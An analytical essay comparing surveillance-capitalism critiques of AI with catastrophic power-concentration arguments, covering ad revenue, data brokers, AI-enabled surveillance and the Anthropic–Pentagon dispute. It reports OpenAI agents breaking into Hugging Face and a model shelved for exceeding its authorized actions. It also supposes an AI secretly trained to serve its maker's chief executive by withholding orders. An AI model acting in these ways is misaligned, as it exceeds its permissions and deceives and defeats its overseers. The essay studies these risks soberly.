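In an interview summarized in OMR's *Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker said that selling advertisers access to user profiles became the technology industry's economic engine, and that AI is the latest product to draw on the industry's data, reach and infrastructure. In a 2024 speech, reprinted in *Meredith Whittaker, Winner of 2024 Helmut Schmidt Future Prize* (2024), she called AI primarily a way of "marketing the derivatives of mass surveillance" and of concentrated computing power.

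Her former colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group she co-founded, date the decisive turn to around 2012, when it became clear that existing methods improved greatly with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both and moved quickly to hire the researchers. Amba Kak, who co-leads the institute, thinks weak American rules on data protection and competition let these companies build their dominance on surveillance in the first place.

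The events of 2012 support only part of this. That year a neural network, a type of machine learning model, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin after training on more than a million labeled pictures. Its basic design was decades old, as Whittaker says, but three researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which didn't require advertising money. The companies that later built models thousands of times larger did need a great deal of money, from advertising or elsewhere.

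Whittaker's argument is also stronger on money and computing than on data. Language models learn mainly from books, websites and computer code. Developers may have taken this material without permission, but it differs from the searches, clicks and locations that advertising companies record.

The money behind today's AI came from several businesses. Advertising brought in about 83 percent of Alphabet's $161 billion revenue in 2019, according to Current Affairs, so it paid for much of Google's AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic grew without an advertising business, but they have relied on computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Microsoft and Amazon had grown rich mostly from software, shopping and cloud computing. Whittaker is therefore right that today's AI depends on a few companies that were already powerful, but surveillance made only some of them powerful.

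Even a complete account of AI's origins wouldn't necessarily explain what makes it dangerous now. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed skill with software, and consumer profiles wouldn't have helped them. Even if advertising had paid for every chip they ran on, banning it afterward wouldn't have made them less capable of the break-in.

### What the developers sell

Frontier developers have three main sources of income. People pay for subscriptions to chatbots. Businesses pay for services built around the models, or for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model. Developers usually charge for API access by the amount of text. Advertisers have also paid since February 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States.

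On August 31, OpenAI announced that its advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, about 200 days after it began. Mynavi News' *OpenAIの広告事業、わずか200日で10億ドル規模に成長* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses ads according to the current conversation and can also use data from the user's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. The data from that wider use is a clear case of behavioral surplus. OpenAI says that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations.

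OpenAI's billion dollars in advertising revenue is at most 2.5 percent of its total revenue, which The Business Times put at an annual rate above $40 billion in August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). StartupCafe's *ChatGPT, jucător pe piața de publicitate online* reports that ads go to people on the free and Go plans, who make up most of ChatGPT's one billion weekly users. OpenAI therefore earns an average of $1 to $2 a year in advertising from each of them, while someone on a $20 monthly plan pays $240 a year.

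Anthropic, which ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking OpenAI's decision to sell ads, is a sharper test. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that the company's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That number comes from a single unnamed source, but Anthropic has become one of the leading developers without selling ads, which shows that building the most capable systems does not require selling predictions about users.

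Investors might still be paying for future advertising. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that OpenAI's valuation, then $300 billion, reflected the expected value of exclusive access to billions of people's behavioral data. OpenAI's current income gives this little support, but the company projects $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, according to Digiday's *Here's what OpenAI needs to do to reach its billion-dollar ad ambitions*. If the number of users stayed the same, that would be $100 to $200 a year from each, which would give OpenAI a strong reason to learn as much about them as it could.

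The projection may be far too optimistic. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026), advertising agencies were saying a few days before the announcement that they weren't seeing results. Other buyers told Digiday that they had money to spend but that ChatGPT had too few places to show their ads.

OpenAI's move into advertising resembles Google's in 2001. Google's founders had warned in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", but they adopted advertising anyway when investors wanted revenue. StartupCafe reports that OpenAI faces similar pressure to justify a valuation of $852 billion. Both cases support Zuboff's claim that economic pressure can override what a technology's makers first wanted. They support Morozov's theory equally well, since each company added advertising when it needed money.

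### Rivalry and capability

The best parts of these arguments are compatible. Companies compete for customers and investors, and governments compete for military and economic advantage. Both fear that a rival will get better AI first, so they pay for larger models and more computing power. The resulting systems can do work that once required people, and this capability is dangerous whatever the motive for building it.

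Commercial interests also influence what kind of AI companies build. Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute's other co-executive director, points out that some of the many ways to build AI use much less energy. She thinks the industry settled on very large models because the cloud computing companies that dominated it could afford them more easily than smaller competitors could. If she is right, different incentives might have led to less concentrated systems.

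In this combined view, the business model affects how fast capability grows and who gets it. It needn't involve selling predictions or even be profitable. In 2025 the AI Now Institute described an industry "without a clear business model" in which a handful of firms were still poised to capture the market. Investors had given these firms power before anyone knew how they would profit.

Zuboff's puppet metaphor works only up to a point. Economic pressure may determine what engineers build, but unlike a puppet, which is useless once its master leaves, an advanced AI system could keep working for whoever took control of it, including a government that seized it from a bankrupt company.

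### Pauses and the pressure to continue

A policy change at Anthropic in February 2026 bears on how far rivalry controls AI developers. The company replaced the policy under which it had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

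Zuboff's thesis does not easily explain this, because a company without an advertising business gave up a restraint for competitive reasons. Morozov's account of competition explains it much better. Anthropic could reply that a pause by one company achieves little if a less careful rival takes its place. That may be true, but its competitors could say the same, so the argument gives none of them a reason to stop first.

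OpenAI's behavior that summer points the other way. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training for two weeks and, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of another model, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. In both cases the company accepted delays because of what its systems had done, even while it was raising money from investors, so economic pressure didn't decide everything.

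These pauses were limited, however. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model less than a week after the large training run resumed. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution, since another break-in could have led to lawsuits and new regulation.

A company's source of income doesn't reliably predict whether it will hold back for safety. Meta, which depends on advertising, delayed a model over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg used this delay to suggest that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. An advertising company, a subscription company and a company with both kinds of income have all had to weigh safety against speed, and their choices haven't differed in the way Zuboff's theory would suggest. Three companies in one year are too few to show what does explain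 the differences.

Amodei's September proposal treats rivalry as the main obstacle. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the outside evaluators, and Amodei left the slowdown to joint action by companies and countries. Admitting evaluators harms a company much less than falling behind. Governments may refuse to cooperate for similar reasons. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that Trump had rejected restraint even as people who ran the companies were asking for it. He wasn't in the business of selling predictions about people's behavior, so a ban on advertising wouldn't have changed his position.

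### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the inference from capability to power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, because people and organizations have to learn to use it, and because regulators and customers demand evidence before trusting it with anything important.

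Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, which depends on much more than intelligence. A model might diagnose a disease better than any doctor, but a hospital still has to buy it, connect it to patient records and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Somebody can refuse at each step. People can also limit what a system may do, monitor it and shut it down, as they do with other dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that restricting AI to a few trusted organizations would be a mistake, because it would create the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

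OpenAI's advertising business is a small example of the friction they describe. The company had some of the best models in the world and a billion weekly users, but its capability didn't automatically turn into power. It still had to negotiate with advertisers and satisfy their demands, since they wanted better measurement and, according to Digiday, objected to its contracts.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seriously weakens any claim that the developer of the best model would soon control the economy. It also restores some importance to the business model, since a company that needs customers has to offer them something they want. But the argument is weaker where an owner can use a system without anyone else's agreement. A developer can use AI in its own research without asking a regulator, and OpenAI's agents didn't need Hugging Face to adopt anything before they broke in. Narayanan and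 Kapoor can answer that better security would have stopped the agents, and that defenders can use AI too. But the defenders would then have to improve as quickly as the attackers, whereas a hospital that doubts a new model can wait to adopt it.

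## Government use of commercial data with AI

An intelligence agency can buy records of people's movements and have a model analyze them without those people's consent. Both arguments apply here, because companies collect the data for the reasons Zuboff describes, and AI can do the analysis that states once had too few analysts to do.

### From an app to a government office

Suppose a man installs a free weather app and lets it use his location. The app contains code from another company, which pays the developer and receives the phone's coordinates many times a day, along with an advertising identifier that lets advertisers recognize the same phone in different apps. Ad auctions can also share his location. When an app offers ad space, it may send the identifier and location to dozens of potential bidders, and a company can keep those details without buying an ad.

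Data brokers buy personal data from many such sources, combine it and resell it. In a complaint announced in December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the broker Gravy Analytics claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion mobile devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold location data for government use. Even without names, location records can usually be used to identify a phone's owner, because they show where the phone is at night and during working hours.

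American police generally need a warrant, based on probable cause, to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Supreme Court established this in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned records the government had forced phone companies to hand over. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to data anyone can buy, because brokers sell it willingly. A 1986 privacy law also restricts what phone and email companies may give the government, but it doesn't cover most brokers. Agencies can therefore buy records similar to those they would need a warrant to demand.

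The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it bought phone location data and didn't think it needed a warrant to use it. Its staff had received permission to search the American part of the data five times in two and a half years. That number is small, but the limit came from the agency's own policy, which it could change. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the bill did not pass the Senate.

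A panel of advisers examined these purchases in a January 2022 report to the Director of National Intelligence, whose office published it in June 2023. The panel thought commercial data had intelligence value. It also found that the data covered nearly everyone, and that much of it was as sensitive as information agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel observed that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result. It warned that someone could use the data to identify everyone at a protest. One of its main recommendations was that the agencies catalog what they were buying, which suggests that nobody had a complete list.

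Agencies haven't always followed their internal rules on commercial data. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and the Secret Service had all failed to follow privacy policies when they bought and used phone location data.

### What the reading used to cost

At the end of the 1980s, the East German secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people, or one for every 180 citizens in a country of about 16.4 million. It also had about 189,000 informants. Together, employees and informants made up about one in every 59 people. At the same ratios, the United States would need about 1.9 million secret police and 3.9 million informants.

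If all 91,000 employees had done nothing but read, and each had read a thousand 100-word messages per working day, they would have read 91 million messages a day, between five and six for each citizen. If each employee cost $40,000 a year in today's money, this would have cost about $3.6 billion a year.

A language model would process about 200 tokens (the word fragments that developers use to set prices) for each message, including short instructions and a one-line verdict. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the same 91 million messages would cost $18,200 a day, or about $4.6 million over 250 working days, which is about 1/800 of the wages. A model that cost ten times as much would still cost only about 1/80 of the wages.

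This comparison leaves out the cost of getting the messages, and American agencies generally need a warrant to read private ones. Brokers mostly sell records of where people go, what they browse and what they buy, which a model could also summarize. Reading 10,000 tokens of these records for each of 340 million Americans once a year would cost $3.4 million at the same price, plus whatever the brokers charged.

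Investigating the model's mistakes would cost more. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would raise 91,000 false alarms a day, one for every member of the Stasi's staff. A government would still need many investigators if it wanted to arrest only the right people. If it didn't care, it could use far fewer, though it would still need officers to make the arrests unless machines replaced them too. The Stasi's informants also reported on private conversations at home, which data brokers don't sell, though that could change if more homes have microphones.

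### Unrest and facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether AI surveillance helps an autocratic government. They compared 9,267 instances of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government contracts. After unrest in an area, its local government bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

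Governments buy facial recognition where they expect unrest, so simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less wouldn't show whether it works. The study instead used the weather, which doesn't depend on what the police have bought. People are more likely to protest on a fine day than in a storm. In areas that had bought more facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

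The companies also benefited. In the two years after winning a police contract, they produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and his co-authors conclude that autocracy and AI innovation may strengthen each other, which challenges the view that repression holds back a country's technology.

The news database probably misses many protests, especially where censors are active, and areas that bought more cameras may have changed their policing in other ways. Less unrest also doesn't show that the regime will last longer. But the study provides some of the best evidence that AI surveillance reduces resistance, and the systems it covers can do little more than recognize faces.

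### Crude systems can be enough

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argued that AI surveillance was giving states more power over citizens and that this did not require human-level AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, examined how this happens in six systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, Russia and China, following each from the original idea through testing to use. They found that many of the same features enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, including merged databases, gaps in the law and safeguards that users ignored. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

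Moscow's Sfera system lets metro passengers pay with their faces. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and former protesters reported arrests just before major holidays. In Xinjiang, a police platform gathers location, medical and utility records on Uyghurs, but according to investigations cited by Sania and colleagues, it used simple rules rather than machine learning to select people for detention. Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify targets in Gaza, reportedly made mistakes in about 10 percent of cases, and some analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each target. The military says its analysts verify that targets meet legal requirements.

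The American case is the most similar to that of the data brokers. Flock Safety, a private company, has license plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and many of its customers are businesses and homeowners' associations that own the data their cameras collect. These customers can share the data informally with the police, which gives federal agencies a way around state restrictions. Officers have to give a reason for each search, but their reasons are often too vague for an auditor to check. With so many owners and users, it is hard to hold anyone responsible.

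Sania and colleagues conclude that AI can enable authoritarian practices without highly capable models. This weakens the claim that the danger comes mainly from capability, because a government that tolerates errors can do great harm with ordinary software and enough data. But they chose only six systems and didn't study what restrains them, so systems with similar features may not produce similar results. For example, Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model and scrapped it after finding that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process, while the system in Xinjiang helped authorities detain people on a huge scale.

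Zuboff's distinction between instrumentarian and totalitarian power is also harder to maintain when governments buy commercial data, because a company can be indifferent to its users' beliefs and still sell their records to a government that cares what they believe.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out over what the government may do with such records. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the background. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous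 warfare. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two prohibitions.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (quoted in Fortune, *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands*, 2026). Common Dreams reported that he objected to a company setting the terms for military decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never tried to interfere in particular operations and that its exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

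Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that some mass surveillance is legal because the law hasn't kept up with AI, so a contract for lawful uses would not exclude it without Anthropic's exception. His example was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

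If an agency legally bought records on everyone in Ohio and had Claude write a profile of each person, the department's terms would probably allow it, but Anthropic's would forbid it. Even if the department had no such plan, its proposed contract would have left that decision to the government.

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons for different reasons. He thought they might eventually prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them and that proper safeguards didn't exist.

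On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept. Otherwise, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it, and refused on Thursday. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

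### Two courts

The department relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on almost all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what one of the laws allowed. The government first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it, but backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

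On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the law depended on what the company did, not why. Anthropic had admitted building restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these would stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law didn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

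The two courts emphasized different ways a developer can limit its customers. Lin noted that the restrictions on the department's use of Claude were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model. The appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic might train the model to refuse. Both can be right, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivery and still have no control over it afterward.

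The appeals ruling lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court still hadn't decided, but Morse (2026) thought it would probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

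### Data, capability and contract terms

In the dispute, data, AI capability and the power to arrest people were separate sources of power. The brokers who had the data couldn't arrest anyone. Anthropic had the AI capability, but it didn't sell location records or know exactly what the department did with Claude. Its contract gave it some power over the government's use of Claude, but not of other companies' models. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns.

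If the next-best model cost twice as much to run, the yearly profile of every American would cost $6.8 million instead of $3.4 million, which would hardly deter a government that wanted it. A single developer's refusal matters much more when its model can do something no other model can. A refusal can also draw attention to a little-known practice, as Anthropic's did.

OpenAI says its defense contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). How much the surveillance ban protects people depends on whether it covers profiles made from purchased records and whether anyone outside the Defense Department can check compliance.

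The department's objection to Anthropic's veto was reasonable, because voters can't remove Amodei, just as they couldn't remove the Apple and Google executives who set the rules for pandemic apps. But the government went further than choosing another supplier. If its designation stands, other developers will know that they could lose defense contracts, and customers who do defense work, by refusing a use of their models.

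A law requiring a warrant for purchased data would avoid both problems, because it would apply whichever model an agency used and would also cover the crude software that Sania and colleagues describe. Zuboff's focus on the trade in data therefore leads to a better remedy here than a focus on capability does. The remedy has become more urgent as AI has become more capable, since an agency that bought the same records in 2016 would have needed far more people to make sense of them. The law wouldn't stop the government from using AI on the tax, immigration and benefit records it already holds, so Congress would have to write separate rules for those.

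## Whether the catastrophic framing only renames old concerns

The renaming objection holds that AI safety researchers have given a new name to a problem that Zuboff and others described years earlier. For example, the case for requiring a warrant for purchased data rests on a privacy argument older than any language model. If that practical remedy can be justified without mentioning coups or permanent dictatorship, perhaps mentioning them adds only drama. The objection depends on two premises. The first is that each catastrophic claim about AI and power can be restated as a claim about more data, wider reach or better systems. The second is that a claim which loses nothing when restated this way describes no new danger.

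Zuboff stresses continuity. In July 2026, HuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* summarized a newspaper column in which she called generative AI a second phase of the same appropriation. She argued that companies that had taken people's searches and clicks were now taking their writing, voices and faces to train models, again without effective consent. She was already using alarming language five years earlier. Hayward (2021), in *Shoshana Zuboff on why Big Tech is the biggest threat to democracy*, quoted her warning of a "muted, sanitised tyranny", and the magazine introduced the interview by saying she saw the technology giants as an existential risk.

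A restatement can be partly accurate and still mislead people about what to do. Calling a car a faster horse is right about its speed, but a town that relied on that description would build stables instead of gas stations. Restating a catastrophic claim as an older concern fails in the same way if it would lead people to expect the wrong outcome or choose the wrong remedy.

### Three claims in Zuboff's terms

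Suppose a defense ministry uses an AI system to pass orders to its units, and the developer's chief executive has secretly trained the system to serve him in a crisis. Zuboff could say that he has taken decision rights that belonged to the ministry. That describes the secrecy and the loss of control well, but not how he would use his power. Zuboff's instrumentarian power works by predicting and modifying what people do. The executive's system could withhold orders from the units that would have stopped him, without needing behavioral data or buyers for predictions.

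Governments have always feared traitors, as a critic might point out, but human traitors have to recruit each other. If a plot needs 50 officers and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody talks is about 0.5 percent. That chance rises to 73 percent if the plot needs only three engineers, who train one disloyal model that the ministry then copies 50 times.

The case of a state that needs no taxpayers is much easier to restate in Zuboff's terms. She would say that the organic reciprocities between rulers and population have broken down, which already covers most of the intelligence curse argument. But users in her account can at least withhold their data, so people who think of such a state in her terms could rely on leverage they no longer have.

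A regime without succession is the hardest of the three to restate as an older concern. More surveillance might protect a ruler from conspirators, but the claim here is that an AI system could keep applying his instructions after he dies. Zuboff has no term for power that lasts in this way. She writes that the democratic order "retains the legitimate authority to contradict, interrupt, and abolish" what surveillance capitalists do, which assumes that a working democracy still exists. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to restore it, and they add that this could happen even if people survived and lived comfortably. Describing the harm as more surveillance would leave out the loss of any way to recover.

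The renaming objection therefore fails for AI systems inside a government that are secretly loyal to someone else, and for regimes that outlive their founders by handing power to machines. It mostly succeeds for states that no longer need taxpayers. It also succeeds for many of the fears about AI advisers that favor the companies behind them, since critics of search engines and online marketplaces have long described that kind of bias. The first two dangers can't be described in Zuboff's terms, but they are also the parts of the catastrophic argument with the least evidence. Nobody has publicly reported a case of the first, and the second has never happened.

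### The distraction objection

Other critics think talk of catastrophe is harmful because it distracts from the power companies already have. In May 2023, more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An article in The Nation replied that such warnings were drowning out stories about companies that used AI to take artists' work, control workers and expand private surveillance.

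The article called the warnings a marketing strategy that also helped established companies shape the rules. It noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the statement but threatened to withdraw from the European Union if it went ahead with regulation. He had proposed a system in which only companies with the resources to invest in safety could develop AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said the companies should set the limits themselves because nobody in government could "get it right". The article concluded that Silicon Valley, rather than AI, was the existential risk.

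El Louadi makes a similar case in his 2025 paper, drawing on Whittaker and Zuboff. He divides AI risks into observable ones, such as job losses and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as a superintelligent system that escapes human control. He thinks that when people confuse the two, governments and funders spend money and attention on systems that don't exist, dominant companies avoid antitrust and privacy rules by presenting themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

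His evidence that the speculative risks are remote ends in 2025, and he accepts that it can't rule out later acceleration. His categories also weaken the distraction objection when the feared catastrophe is itself a concentration of power. He classes concentrated power as observable, so researchers who warn about it are hardly changing the subject. They could still draw attention to the wrong part of the problem, because a legislator who spends a year on preventing a coup in 2035 may have no time to examine a merger this year.

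*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the distraction argument into premises and questions each. One premise is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did bring in money, the argument would still need evidence that the money kept people from dealing with present harms. The paper also notes that companies have recently expressed strong concern about immediate harms in public, because those harms affect their brands.

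### What experiments show about distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

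In each experiment, one group read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, along with their opening lines. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

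The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

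*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants read a handful of headlines once, and these were about existential threats in general, not about a small group seizing power. The participants also didn't have to choose between worries, as a newspaper editor with room for one story about AI does, or a committee with time for one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open its effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

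The experiments also can't show whether companies use talk of catastrophe when they lobby. A company could persuade a dozen officials to write rules that only rich developers can follow, and surveys of the public wouldn't detect it.

The actions of governments and funders in 2023 provide mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms soon afterward. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November were about extreme dangers. Nobody knows what these governments and funders would have done without the warnings about extinction.

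Talk of extinction may also rally too few people to be much of a distraction from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it hasn't produced lasting public mobilization, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want to mobilize the public, so they have a practical reason to find out what works but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, campaigners who talk mainly about extinction may be wasting their own effort more than they are drawing effort away from other causes.

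### What the older critics keep in view

The older critics pay much more attention to consent. When a company trains a model on a singer's voice without asking her, it wrongs her even if nobody ever uses the model to seize power. An argument about the distribution of power in 2040 doesn't obviously cover her complaint. Her dignity is also at stake, because the company has treated part of her as material for its own purposes. The Irish Times' *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’* (2023) proposes a "right to sanctuary", since individuals can't realistically opt out by themselves.

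These critics also name real companies and point to people who have already been harmed. The Nation's article accuses Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, of building a "deportation machine that terrorizes migrants". 80,000 Hours illustrates its fears with an invented company. That is useful for thinking about something that hasn't happened, but people can sue a real company and investigate its contracts. The company can also respond to the accusation, and readers can check who is right.

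Catastrophic arguments treat labor mainly as something AI will replace. The older critics point out that people, including the underpaid workers in the Global South whom The Nation mentions, still do much of the work behind AI. Companies hire people to label images and judge models' answers, and these workers could in principle strike. One test of whether AI companies still depend on people is therefore how many such workers they have and how easily the companies could replace them.

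Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, like Kasirzadeh, argue that present harms from AI can make existential risks worse. But that would be a poor reason to care only about the victims whose harms add to those risks. A man wrongly detained by police because of a faulty face match has the same claim to redress whether or not his case makes a future dictatorship more likely.

### How specialists rate the danger

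*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries compared 24 risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

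The experts gave power centralization an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, which placed it fourth. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the order among these four means little. The experts thought there was an 18 percent chance that power centralization would cause a catastrophe if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, with a margin of error from about 12 to 25 percent. When asked for their three main concerns, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralization, second to the 26.8 percent who chose weapons and cyberattacks.

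The experts' scale counted both authoritarian lock-in and a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophes, so the 18 percent isn't an estimate of the chance of permanent dictatorship. The category's full name was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so one expert might have imagined a coup while another imagined a few companies taking most of the profits. The result shows that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but not which of the two literatures they agree with.

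The experts expected practical, cost-effective measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about two-fifths, from 18 to 11 percent. For the risk that competition leads developers to release unsafe systems, they expected a cut of more than half, from about 17 to 7 percent. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organizations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it.

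Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Their experts also disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a clearer track record, such as cybercrime. To explain why the danger persists, the researchers cite the argument that AI could weaken checks that depend on human labor and consent. But they assign the problem to competition policy, labor protection and governance, and think developers' safety teams can't solve it. They combine a fear from the newer literature with remedies familiar to the older critics.

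### What each side would do

The older critics mainly want to limit what companies may take and how large they may become. Zuboff wants democracies to abolish the trade in behavior, and The Irish Times reports that she hopes European laws on digital services and markets will be stepping stones. Doctorow wants governments to break up monopolies. *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026) reports that he wants people to be angry about monopoly without being blindly terrified of AI. Doctorow told Salon (2026) that the only solution is to pop the AI bubble and salvage what people can. A crash might ruin many investors, but capable models would still exist, and whoever bought them cheaply could run them.

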